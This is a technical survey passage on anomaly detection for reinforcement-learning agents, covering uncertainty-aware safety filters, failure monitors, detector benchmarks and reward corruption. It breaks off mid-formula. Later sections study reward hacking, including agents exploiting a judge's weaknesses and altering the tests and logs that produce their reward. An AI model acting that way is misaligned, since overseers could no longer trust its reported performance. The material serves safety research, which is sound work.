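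Accurate reward prediction does not show that a model is safe to plan with. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on the Cheetah task. Models with larger errors in predicting the body's movement earned less reward (rank correlation −0.90), although all five predicted reward with little error. The largest model was among the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting movement, and its performance collapsed. Five related models on one task are not enough to establish a rule, but they show that a model can predict reward well and movement poorly.

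### Filters that treat uncertainty as a hazard

A safety filter checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a failure. With a world model, the filter can make this check in imagination. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, begin with a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative in states that a classifier recognises as failures. Leaving out a discount factor, the safety value of a state is

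V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the state that the model predicts after action a. V is the worst margin on the best available path. If it is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure. The filter lets an action through if the next state has a value above a small positive limit, and otherwise substitutes the safest action.

A model can defeat such a filter by imagining an escape. Seo and colleagues show a simulated car that drives towards a forbidden area missing from the training data. In the model's imagination, the car jumps out of the area to a safe position, so the filter sees no danger. Their remedy, UNISafe, is to count uncertainty itself as a failure by replacing the margin with

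min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where u is the uncertainty of the step that led to z, ε is a conformal threshold and κ is a positive constant. For the cart, let ε = 0.5 and κ = 1. An advance beyond 2 m on the side track has a margin of at most 0.5 − 0.975 = −0.475. The filter would let the cart drive to 2 m, where it can still stop safely, and then replace "advance" with "stop". The cart would not touch the gate, but it would not reach the dock either.

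Calculating u for the step rather than for the predicted state matters. In the car test, UNISafe recognised 95% of unsafe states. A filter that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar recognised 56%, because the imagined escapes ended in familiar places.

Seo and colleagues then simulated a robot arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block must land on the bottom one. They ran each method from 1,000 starting positions:

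| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with randomness included in u | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it overrode more than a third of the policy's steps. In the last row, the filter also avoided outcomes that were merely random and often failed to finish, which is why it needs to separate ignorance from randomness. Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had fallen, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter for known failures only.

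*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea while the agent is still learning. Its filter steers the agent away from failures and from regions where the model is uncertain, and becomes less restrictive as new data make the model more certain. According to Frauenknecht and colleagues, it reduced failures a hundredfold compared with methods that only keep the expected number of failures below a set limit, though it gives no strict guarantee.

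These filters protect an agent more from its own moves into unfamiliar states than from changes in the world. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. If the floor becomes slippery after a plan has started, the plan's predictions and their uncertainty don't change, because the model has no information about the new conditions. The change can appear only in new observations, and even then, disagreement often failed to detect it in Khan and Šiljak's tests.

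### Adapting after a sudden change

An agent that keeps learning can revise its model once it sees the evidence. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) tested this in NovGrid's small grid worlds by comparing DreamerV2, PPO (a standard algorithm without a world model), and his own method, WorldCloner.

WorldCloner's world model is a list of rules, each giving the conditions under which an action has a certain effect. When an observed step contradicts a rule, the method splits the rule so that it no longer covers that case, and adds a new rule for what happened. The method then trains the policy in a simulation built from the revised rules. A single contradiction can therefore change the model, whereas a neural network usually needs many examples to change.

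The results, averaged over three runs, depended on the kind of change:

- When a different key began to open the door, Dreamer adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO.
- When harmless lava became harmful, Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted equally fast, and PPO never fully recovered.
- When harmful lava became safe and opened a shortcut, WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and Dreamer never found the shortcut.

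The last result fits the earlier point about pessimistic errors. An agent that avoids lava still reaches the goal by the old route, where every step goes as its model predicts, so a surprise detector would not raise an alarm. Whether an agent finds such a shortcut probably depends on how it explores. When Balloch compared exploration methods on a similar change, only some found the new route.

Adaptation is also less useful when the first mistake has serious consequences. An agent in a grid world can walk into harmful lava and try again, but a surgical robot needs a monitor that stops it before it makes a mistake.

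### Monitors that compare predictions with outcomes

Huang and colleagues' surgical monitor caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs with a wrist camera. It uses flow matching, a technique that trains a network to turn random noise into data in small steps. Here the data are compressed features of a camera image, and the network also receives four earlier images and the four commands that followed them. Different noise gives different images, all of which could plausibly result from the same commands.

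The monitor scores the image that actually appeared by running the process backwards to recover the noise that would have produced it. The score is the squared distance of this noise from the centre of its distribution, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds its conformal threshold. For the cart, an ideal version of the process would turn noise x into an advance of 1.00 + 0.05x m. An advance of 0.6 m would then correspond to x = −8 and a score of 64, the square of the cart's transition score.

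Huang and colleagues also tried two simpler scores from the same world model. Both missed most of the failures, which shows that a good world model is not enough for a good monitor. The first score, the error against a single predicted image, caught 19.7% of the failures, with false alarms in 7.5% of the successful runs. It penalises normal variation, since many different images can be correct. The second, the spread among 16 predicted images, does not depend on what happened next and caught only 4.1% of the failures.

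The failures included both odd images and odd responses. The table shows the failures detected by the full monitor, by a version that doesn't receive the commands, and by a detector that scores one moment at a time. All three use the wrist camera.

| Fault | Full monitor | Without commands | One moment at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood on the lens (needle task) | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
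| Needle slips | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Arm moves differently from its commands | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Camera freezes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Blood on the lens makes the image unusual, so any of the three can detect it. A slipping needle can be detected from a sequence of images, even without the commands. An arm that moves incorrectly is an unusual response, which is much easier to recognise with the commands. The frozen camera is an observation anomaly, but each frozen image looks ordinary. The fault is detectable only because the image should have changed after the robot's commands. An operator can't tell from the alarm alone which kind of fault occurred.

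This monitor detects failures only after they start, with an average delay of 0.98 seconds. The delay ranged from 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens to 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unusual position. The monitor did better on faults that the researchers caused (98.7%) than on the policy's own mistakes (87.8%), so the overall rate may overstate how well it would do in ordinary use.

Khan and Šiljak's one-step surprise is a simpler score of the same kind. It measures the distance between the predicted features of the next image and its actual features. They simulated 200 pairs of runs, each with one disturbed run and an undisturbed twin. When an unseen force shoved the block, surprise rose at that same step to 5.08 times its value in the twin run. Disagreement didn't change at that step because the shove had not yet entered the models' input. An increase in friction raised surprise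 to only 1.30 times the twin's value, which would be hard to separate from ordinary variation. A robot in use doesn't have an undisturbed twin run for comparison.

The score covers the whole image, so it can reflect an odd image as well as an odd response. It can also miss an error in the one quantity that matters. Vakalis changed Cheetah's actions and compared the real effect after five steps with the effect that three LeWorldModel networks predicted. The overall predicted change in the features pointed in nearly the right direction, but the predictions of running speed were worse than assuming the actions had no effect.

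*MAIA* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that warns of anomalies before they occur in robot tasks such as inserting plugs and wiping surfaces. From recent images, contact forces and the robot's planned actions, a world model predicts the images and forces of the next 50 steps, or 1.7 seconds. A second network uses these predictions to estimate the probability of an anomaly, such as jamming or lost contact, and the monitor raises an alarm when that probability exceeds 0.5. The world model learned only from normal runs, but the second network learned from labelled anomalies. The probability therefore depends on whether the predicted response resembles those anomalies, and the monitor may miss other kinds.

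Qiao and colleagues tested the method on 30 recorded runs of each of 18 tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of anomalous time windows and the share of normal ones that the method classifies correctly. It was 0.765 on 13 familiar tasks and 0.710 on five new tasks, after training on ten runs of each new task. Guessing would give 0.5. At 0.765, the method could be misclassifying 23.5% of normal windows, which would interrupt most runs. The median warning came 28 steps (0.93 seconds) before the anomaly on familiar tasks and 25 steps (0.84 seconds) on new ones. These medians include only the anomalies that the method flagged in advance, which were 46% of anomalies on familiar tasks and 41% on new ones.

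Force was the most useful input. Without it, balanced accuracy on familiar tasks fell to 0.665, slightly below the 0.689 of a version that used only images. A cloth that has lost contact with a surface can look almost the same as one that is wiping it, and the planned movement is identical in both cases.

Qiao and colleagues also used the monitor to choose actions. A fixed policy proposed eight action sequences, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest predicted probability of an anomaly. Over 30 real trials per task, this raised the success rate from 52.6% to 61.5%, but it made no difference in insertion tasks. The robot chose among only eight proposals from a competent policy, so it had few chances to pick a sequence that the monitor wrongly rated as safe. A planner that searched thousands of sequences for the lowest predicted probability would be more likely to find one.

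## How well each kind of anomaly is detected

Most teams tested these monitors on their own tasks and faults, so their results can't be used to compare kinds of anomaly. Three studies ran several detectors on a shared set of faults. Observation anomalies mostly look easier to detect than transition anomalies in these studies, but the faults also differed in other ways.

### Noise that changes its pattern

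In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues tested detectors on a change in noise that leaves its size the same. Their simulated tasks were noisy from the first step, and they trained each policy with that noise. At a random moment in each run, they made the noise depend on its own value one or two steps earlier.

In the simplest test, the observation was pure noise, and the anomaly was that the noise became correlated over time. PEDM, which scores errors in one-step predictions, had an AUROC of 0.51 for one-step correlation and 0.50 for two-step correlation. The best prediction of uncorrelated noise is its average, so PEDM's error depended only on the size of the noise, which the anomaly did not change. DEXTER, which computes hundreds of statistics from the last ten readings, scored 0.89 and 0.83.

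The researchers then added the noise to the observations in three control tasks, where PEDM averaged 0.59 and DEXTER averaged 0.83. When they added it to the state instead, in two of the tasks, PEDM averaged 0.57 and DEXTER averaged 0.70. PEDM did well only on one-step correlated observation noise in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target (0.81 to 0.87).

Even 0.59 overstates performance, because Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. No detector can therefore score below 0.5, and chance variation pushes the averages up. The rule also raises the reported result for a detector whose scores fall after a fault, even though an ordinary alarm would miss the fault.

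The results were different for faults that alter individual transitions, such as a change in body mass, an outside force or a constant error in the commands. PEDM did better on severe versions of these faults, averaging 0.93 to DEXTER's 0.65, but DEXTER did better on minor versions, averaging 0.74 to PEDM's 0.65. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using the two detectors together.

A high AUROC didn't always lead to an alarm. When a cart balancing a pole had a severe fault, PEDM with a running sum took at most three steps on average to raise an alarm. In the reaching task, its AUROC was at least 0.95 for four of the five severe faults, but its average time to an alarm for those four ranged from 53 to 201 steps. An average of about 200 means that it missed the fault.

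### Scores that rise without a fault

Nasvytis and colleagues counted the steps before a fault as normal and the steps after it as anomalous. This favours any detector whose score rises during every run. Suppose a detector gives the four steps of a run scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, whether or not there is a fault. If a fault begins at the third step, both anomalous steps score higher than both normal ones, so the AUROC for that run is 1 even though the detector missed the fault. They started faults at random times, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because late steps are still more likely to be anomalous than early ones.

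A matched-time comparison avoids the problem. The researchers run the same policy twice from the same random seed, once with the fault and once without, and compare the detector's scores in the two runs over the time steps after the fault began. In the example, the scores are 3 and 4 in both runs. Of the four possible pairs, the score from the run with the fault is higher in one, lower in one and equal in two. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1 + 2 × 0.5)/4 = 0.5. This is the correct result because the fault did not change the detector's scores.

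Mittag and colleagues used this method in OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026. One of their eight detectors estimates a Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how quickly similar trajectories drift apart. It finds the stretch of normal data most like the current readings and measures how fast the two then separate. Its AUROC was 0.90 in a before-and-after comparison, but it was still 0.81 when the researchers labelled the late steps of normal runs as anomalous. In the matched-time comparison it fell to 0.54, so most of the detector's apparent success came from picking up how late in the run the readings were.

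PEDM fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874. The bias can also make a before-and-after comparison understate how well a detector finds faults. The kernel density detector, for example, had an AUROC of 0.38 on the normal runs with false labels, which means its scores tended to fall as a run went on.

Matched-time comparison also has limits. After a fault in the live simulator, the two runs can diverge, with one lander on the ground while the other is still in the air. The difference in scores then reflects the consequences of the fault as well as the fault itself. For example, the kernel density detector was the best at detecting a stuck engine command (0.919), although it receives no commands, because the fault soon took the lander to unusual places. That may be enough for a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause.

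### Nine faults in a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench includes five observation anomalies and four transition anomalies, with 20 disturbed runs of each. The observation anomalies are:

- noise added to every reading
- dropout, in which readings randomly become zero
- scrambled sensors, in which some sensors' readings appear in the wrong order
- a shift, in which all readings move away from their normal average and vary more
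- a delay of up to ten steps

The transition anomalies are a stuck engine command and three changes that enlarge the lander's movements. The first enlarges them at every step, the second only when the main engine fires, and the third by an amount that grows over 200 steps.

For each fault, the table lists the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC. "Window statistics" is a simpler detector related to DEXTER. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps the detector would flag with a threshold low enough to catch 95% of anomalous steps. The delay is measured at the detector's actual threshold, and a delay of 334 steps means it never raised an alarm.

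| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Dropout | window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Scrambled sensors | window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Shifted readings | kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Stuck engine command | kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
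| Larger movements | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Larger movements, main engine only | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Gradually larger movements | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

Four of the observation anomalies were almost perfectly detectable. The noise was much easier to detect here than in the 2024 tests, probably because it appeared suddenly in clean readings, whereas the earlier runs were noisy throughout. The false-alarm column shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. The best detector of a stuck engine command had an AUROC of 0.919, but it would have to flag half of all normal steps to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

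Each delayed reading looks ordinary on its own, but PEDM had some success detecting the delays because a late reading doesn't match the command recorded at the same moment. Window statistics, which ignore the commands, scored only 0.533.

The score for the main-engine fault may be low partly because of the labels. Mittag and colleagues label every step after the onset as anomalous, but the fault changes the movement only while the main engine fires. Suppose this happens on a share q of the steps. A detector that recognised every altered step and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of about

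q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + q/2.

If the main engine fired on 27% of the steps, this would be about 0.64, the same as PEDM's score. But the labels can't explain why PEDM never raised an alarm for this fault.

### PEDM's late alarms

PEDM had the highest average AUROC over the nine faults (0.874) but also the longest average delay, about 272 of 334 steps. Window statistics had an average AUROC of 0.839 and a delay of 49 steps. PEDM was slow mainly because its threshold was the highest score from a held-out set of normal data, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. One unpredictable moment in that set, such as a rough landing, can therefore determine the threshold for the whole flight. The prediction error during a mid-air fault may then be several times its usual level and still be below the threshold.

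A strict threshold does limit false alarms. If the threshold is the highest of 10,000 normal scores and the scores are independent, a normal stretch of 334 steps has only about a 3% chance of triggering a false alarm. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, the same stretch would produce about 17.

Mittag and colleagues used the 95th percentile for PEDM in their later ACTI experiments, and its average delay was 12.5 steps. The two delays aren't directly comparable, because the faults and most of the environments differed. The shorter delay is also less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps on average, even if nothing was wrong. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which makes the typical wait longer. A fairer measure would compare the delay with the time to the first alarm in the undisturbed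 twin run.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

The ACTI experiments used the lunar lander, a two-link swinging arm called Acrobot, three simulated bodies that walk or run, and a small version of the Atari game *Breakout*. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each environment so that the results would not depend on a single policy.

They also chose how severe to make each fault before running any detector, to avoid picking settings that favoured one method. For each fault and environment, they measured how much different settings changed the recorded data and looked for five distinct levels of effect. They rejected a fault if, for example, a higher setting had a smaller effect. Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 passed. Only four faults passed in all six environments: noise, dropout, shifted readings and a stuck actuator. The main results use these four, so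 the averages leave out delayed readings and changes tied to one action, which were the two hardest faults in the lunar lander benchmark and each failed in four environments.

ACTI had an average matched-time AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. Its lead was largest at the weakest of the five anomaly levels, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. At the strongest levels, the gap was only 0.01 to 0.02. The lead also varied by environment, from 0.104 in *Breakout* to 0.007 for a simulated humanoid.

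ACTI compares forward and backward predictions, an idea inspired by the physics of irreversible processes, but the comparison brought no clear gain. The forward model alone had an AUROC 0.002 higher than the full method, which was not a statistically significant difference, and the backward model alone did about as well. Mittag and colleagues suggest two reasons. Both models learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be closely related. The method also already compares each score with normal scores from the same time step, which may remove the difficulties that comparing the models was supposed to cancel.

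Simpler parts of the method contributed more. At the middle level of severity, averaging the score over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040, and calibrating each time step separately raised it by 0.009. The gain from averaging nearly equals ACTI's overall lead over PEDM (0.041), and PEDM as the paper describes it does no averaging. PEDM with averaging might therefore have come close to ACTI, although the two figures cover different levels of severity.

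Including the agent's commands raised the AUROC by only 0.010. In a pilot study with one policy and a before-and-after comparison, the gain had appeared to be 0.09. Commands probably added little because the policies nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so the command was mostly predictable from the state. Before-and-after comparisons were also biased for many detectors, since eight of the fifteen, including ACTI and PEDM, separated late steps from early ones even on runs without any fault.

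Averaging probably helps with intermittent faults too, because the score stays high between the altered steps. When the dynamics in *Breakout* changed for only one action, ACTI scored 0.89 and PEDM 0.60. Averaging isn't a general solution, since no detector scored above 0.65 on the same type of fault in Acrobot.

### Are observation anomalies easier to detect?

In the lunar lander benchmark, the best AUROCs average 0.94 for the five observation anomalies and 0.84 for the four transition anomalies. Two differences in how the researchers created the faults make this gap hard to interpret.

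The observation anomalies were edited into recordings of normal flights, so the policy had flown with correct readings and never reacted to the faulty ones. The transition anomalies changed the live simulation, and the policy had to respond to them.

Editing a recording can make a fault look easier to detect than it is in a live run. Suppose the sensor on the cart from the earlier sections reads 2 m too high. If an engineer adds 2 m to the readings in a recording of a normal run, the last reading is 12 m, which is outside the training range and easy to detect. If the fault happens during a live run, the cart stops when its sensor reads 10 m, and no reading leaves the training range.

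Other faults could instead become easier to detect when the agent reacts to them. A lander that received late readings might correct its course too late and begin to swing from side to side, making the delay easier to notice than it would be in a recording of a smooth flight.

The second difference is severity. Mittag and colleagues tested enlarged movements at different severities. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.93 when they were 120% larger. That difference is three times the gap between the two kinds of anomaly, so a different choice of severities could have closed or reversed the gap. There is no obvious way to decide how much sensor noise is as severe as a 120% increase in movement size.

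The ACTI experiments don't solve this problem. Their five levels are fractions of the largest effect each fault could produce, and the researchers measured that effect differently for different faults, so the middle level of noise is not equivalent to the middle level of a stuck actuator. In addition, three of the four faults in the main results are observation anomalies edited into recordings, so a high average mostly shows that a detector is good at finding those.

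In an earlier benchmark, Danesh and Fern sent the corrupted readings to the policy during the run, so it could react to them. But in six of their seven environments, every change to the dynamics reduced the agent's reward more than any sensor fault did. In the lunar lander, for instance, the average reward was 214 in normal conditions, between 124 and 186 with a sensor fault, and between 81 and 118 with changed dynamics. A detector could therefore do better on the changed dynamics simply because those faults were more severe.

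The fairest comparison comes from the noise tests of Nasvytis and colleagues, who added the same types of noise to either the observations or the state. In both cases, the noise affected the policy as it ran. They also matched the noise levels by their effect on the agent's reward, choosing amounts that reduced it by about 1%, 25% and 50%. Aljaafari and colleagues later ran DEEDEE, their two-statistic detector, on the same tests. The table gives average AUROCs for the two tasks in which both observation noise and state noise were tested.

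| Detector | Task | Observation noise | State noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | balancing a pole | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| PEDM | reaching a target | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DEXTER | balancing a pole | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DEXTER | reaching a target | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| DEEDEE | balancing a pole | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| DEEDEE | reaching a target | 0.81 | 0.77 |

In five of the six rows, the change was easier to detect in observation noise than in state noise. This is probably because observation noise appears directly in the readings, whereas state noise carries over from one step to the next. State noise therefore makes the readings correlated even before the fault, so a change in the noise's correlation stands out less.

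This is moderate evidence that observation anomalies are easier to detect, for one type of change in two simulated tasks. Equal losses of reward don't guarantee that the disturbances were equally large. The researchers also matched the losses using uncorrelated noise, before the change that the detectors had to find.

Detection scores vary more within each kind of anomaly than they differ on average between the two kinds. On the lunar lander, ACTI scored 0.96 on scrambled sensors but only about 0.68 on delayed readings, though both are observation anomalies. It scored about 0.81 on enlarged movements, a transition anomaly. In *Breakout*, ACTI scored lower on delayed readings (0.68) than on gradually changing dynamics (0.81) or dynamics that changed for one action (0.89). The easiest faults to detect in these studies produced readings, or jumps between readings, that rarely occur in normal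 runs. A delayed sensor produces neither at most steps, so it is harder to detect than many changes in the dynamics.

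## Reward anomalies as signs of misspecification or tampering

None of the detectors compared so far uses the reward, so all of them would miss fault D, in which a faulty counter rewards the cart at the wrong place. Suppose, as in the planning example, that the counter subtracts 1 for each command and adds 20 at the dock. After the fault, it adds the 20 at 5 m instead. The policy is frozen, so the cart drives on to the dock as usual.

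| Command | Reading afterwards | Observation score | Transition score | Normal reward | Reward under fault D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 4 m | 0.33 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 5th | 5 m | 0 | 0 | −1 | 19 |
| 10th | 10 m | 1.67 | 0 | 19 | −1 |

Both scores are the same as on any normal run. A detector that predicted the reward from the reading and the command would be wrong by 20 at both the fifth and tenth commands. It would have to check each step, because the total for the run is 10 with or without the fault.

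Mittag and colleagues ran a test of this kind as a control in their ACTI experiments. They let the reward drift while every other signal stayed the same, and the scores of all the transition detectors remained byte-for-byte identical. None of these detectors takes the reward as input, so this was bound to happen, and the test only confirms that no reward information leaks into them. A running sum that did read the reward went from an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.96 as the drift became more severe. A detector has to read the reward to catch such a fault, but even then a small drift can be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

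### Four causes of an unexpected reward

An operator who notices an odd reward needs to know its cause, because each cause calls for a different response.

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The task changed | The operators move the delivery point to 5 m and reset the counter | Retrain the agent |
| The agent performs worse | On the slippery floor, the cart needs 17 commands and earns 3 instead of 10 | Repair the fault or use the fallback policy |
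| The designers misspecified the reward | The cart should deliver a load, but the counter also pays it for arriving empty | Rewrite the reward |
| Someone or something tampered with the reward process | The cart's software gains access to the counter's log and adds payments | Restore and protect the counter |

Fault D resembles tampering because the process that reports the reward has changed, although here by accident. In the log it looks the same as a changed task, because the cart receives 19 at the fifth command whether the counter is broken or the operators have moved the delivery point.

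On the slippery floor, by contrast, the agent performs poorly, but each reward is still the expected one and only the total falls. A monitor of total reward would therefore catch the slippery floor and miss fault D, while a step-by-step reward predictor would do the opposite.

Both monitors can miss a misspecified reward. If the counter has always rewarded empty arrivals, the training data contain those rewards, and a cart that learns to skip the loading stop gets its reward sooner. The reward is anomalous only in that it doesn't track the intended task. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward (goal misgeneralisation), and checking the reward won't reveal that problem.

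### Why the observed reward can't reveal its own corruption

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe faulty sensors, badly written rewards and tampering with a single model. They add two things to the usual decision process: a true reward Ṙ(s), which the agent never sees, and a corruption function C, which may differ from state to state. The agent observes

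R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

Where nothing is wrong, the corruption function C_s returns the true reward unchanged. In one example of corrupted reward, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, collecting a high score while losing every race. In another, an imagined house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

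Without further assumptions, the observed rewards don't determine the true ones. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any true reward Ṙ and corruption C, there is a mirror image with true reward 1 − Ṙ(s) and corruption C_s(1 − x). The agent observes the same rewards in both, since

C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

Suppose the cart can park at 5 m or at the dock, and the counter gives a reward of 1 per step at 5 m and 0 at the dock. Either the counter is right, or the true rewards are the reverse. Parking at 5 m for t steps gets a true reward of t in the first case and 0 in the second. However the cart divides t steps between the two places, its true rewards in the two cases add up to t, so in at least one case it gets at most t/2 when it could have got t. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can reduce its worst-case loss below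 half of the largest possible loss. A detector that reads only the states and rewards can't distinguish the two cases.

Limiting the number of corrupt states helps little. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments in which only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and most states give high reward. Even an agent designed to account for possible corruption and maximise the true reward can end up staying in a corrupt state forever. If 100 states might be corrupt, its long-run loss can reach 99% of the maximum reward.

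The agent in these examples learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so observations from other states cannot contradict a corrupt reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, their term for letting the agent learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states and at most one is corrupt. If each state reports only its own reward, say 0 and 1, the agent cannot tell whether both reports are correct, only the first is wrong, or only the second is wrong. If each state reports the rewards of both, and the two reports agree, they must be correct, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

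If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. When q = 2, observations from five different states are enough, because at least three are correct and form a majority. A safe state could be a laboratory where a person evaluates what the agent did elsewhere. For the cart, an inspector at the depot could check whether the load arrived.

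The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent receives a report, not on what the report is about. This is plausible for a broken sensor, but less plausible for a supervisor who misjudges the same behaviour wherever the agent is. All the reports would be wrong in the same way, so the majority would be wrong too.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a way to limit the damage without finding the corrupt states. The agent picks at random from all states whose observed reward is above a certain level, instead of choosing the state with the highest. If no more than 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward in the long run. This again requires that it can stay in any state and that high rewards are common.

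### Detecting a fall in reward

A drop in reward is the simplest reward anomaly to monitor. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a test for frozen agents that needs no model of the environment. Simply comparing the average reward with its normal value wastes information, because rewards are much noisier at some moments of an episode than at others.

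Let X be the list of rewards in an episode and Σ their covariance matrix over normal episodes. The test computes a weighted sum,

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X,

where 1 is a list of ones, and raises an alarm when s falls below a threshold. If the rewards are Gaussian and the fault lowers the expected reward by the same amount at every step, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more faults.

Suppose an episode has two steps whose rewards vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers both rewards by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is only 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum gives the first step a weight of 1 and the noisier step a weight of 1/100. It falls by 1.01 and its standard deviation is about 1, so the fall is about 1 standard deviation, five times as large. A test on the plain sum would need about 25 times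 as many episodes to match it.

Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold by drawing whole episodes at random from recordings and joining them into long simulated runs, which preserves the dependence between rewards within an episode. They allowed a false alarm in 5% of runs of 30 or 50 episodes, and the actual rates were close to that.

Greenberg and Mannor tested their weighted test on a simulated pendulum, a running robot and a humanoid. It detected every increase in the control penalty, usually within a few episodes. A test on the unweighted average reward failed to detect even a tripled penalty in the pendulum task. When the pendulum became shorter, the average reward rose, but the weighted test still raised an alarm because rewards fell at the steps with the highest weights. When the pendulum became longer, rewards at those steps rose slightly while others fell, and the weighted test became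 unreliable. They therefore recommend running it alongside standard tests.

The test can raise the same alarm when the reward function changes and when the robot performs worse, so an alarm doesn't identify the cause. If the penalty on control increases, a frozen agent moves exactly as before but receives less reward. Stronger gravity instead lowers the reward by making the robot perform worse.

The alarm may also come too late. According to Greenberg and Mannor, a monitor should often detect changes within tens of episodes, but critical failures within less than one. Their test can raise an alarm partway through an episode, but only if the reward has already fallen by then. With the cart's under-reading sensor, the first anomaly in the reward is its absence at the dock, just before the wall. Many agents also receive no reward after training, so such a test would have no data.

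### Rewards that rise for the wrong reason

Reward hacking means earning high reward through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the intended task. A test for falling reward will usually miss it because the reward goes up. Testing for unusual rises doesn't solve this, since reward is supposed to rise as an agent learns. A more useful sign is reward that rises while an independent measure of task performance stays flat or falls.

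Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, express this as a gap between the true objective r* and the proxy r̃, the reward used in training:

Δ = r* − r̃.

Reward hacking occurs when training moves an agent towards behaviour with a high proxy reward r̃ and a lower true reward r*. One survey divides hacks into four levels: exaggerating surface features such as length, taking shortcuts in reasoning, exploiting a judge's weaknesses, and changing the tests and logs that produce the reward. Only the last is clearly tampering, because the other three exploit a reward process that still works as its designers built it.

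*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) was an early systematic study of the gap between flawed and true rewards. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They paired each flawed reward with a true reward that the agent never received, then trained agents of different sizes on the flawed rewards.

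In the traffic task, the true aim was to shorten journeys, but the flawed reward measured average speed. Small policies learned to merge a car onto the motorway with little disturbance. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that it never slowed the others down. Suppose 20 cars would all drive at 27 m/s after a merge, but 19 of them would drive at 30 m/s if the last one stayed on the slip road. Stopping that car raises the average speed from 27 to 28.5 m/s, even though it never finishes its journey.

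In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of these, the behaviour changed abruptly once the policy reached a certain size, so the results of smaller policies gave little warning. The reward function stayed the same, so comparing each reward with the one expected for that state and action would have revealed nothing. In most cases, the flawed and true rewards were also strongly correlated overall.

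Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task that looks for anomalies in the agent's behaviour rather than in the reward. Given a trusted policy of moderate quality, a detector must classify another policy as normal or abnormal without access to the true reward.

### Planted flaws in a language model's judge

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often train a language model on scores from a second language model, which grades each answer against written criteria. If this judge has a hidden bias, training can amplify it, much as a planner exploits errors in a world model. Researchers can't easily study such cases because they don't know the true quality of the answers or when the model began exploiting the bias.

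Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the flaw themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the training reward is

proxy reward = judge's score + 0.5 × b,

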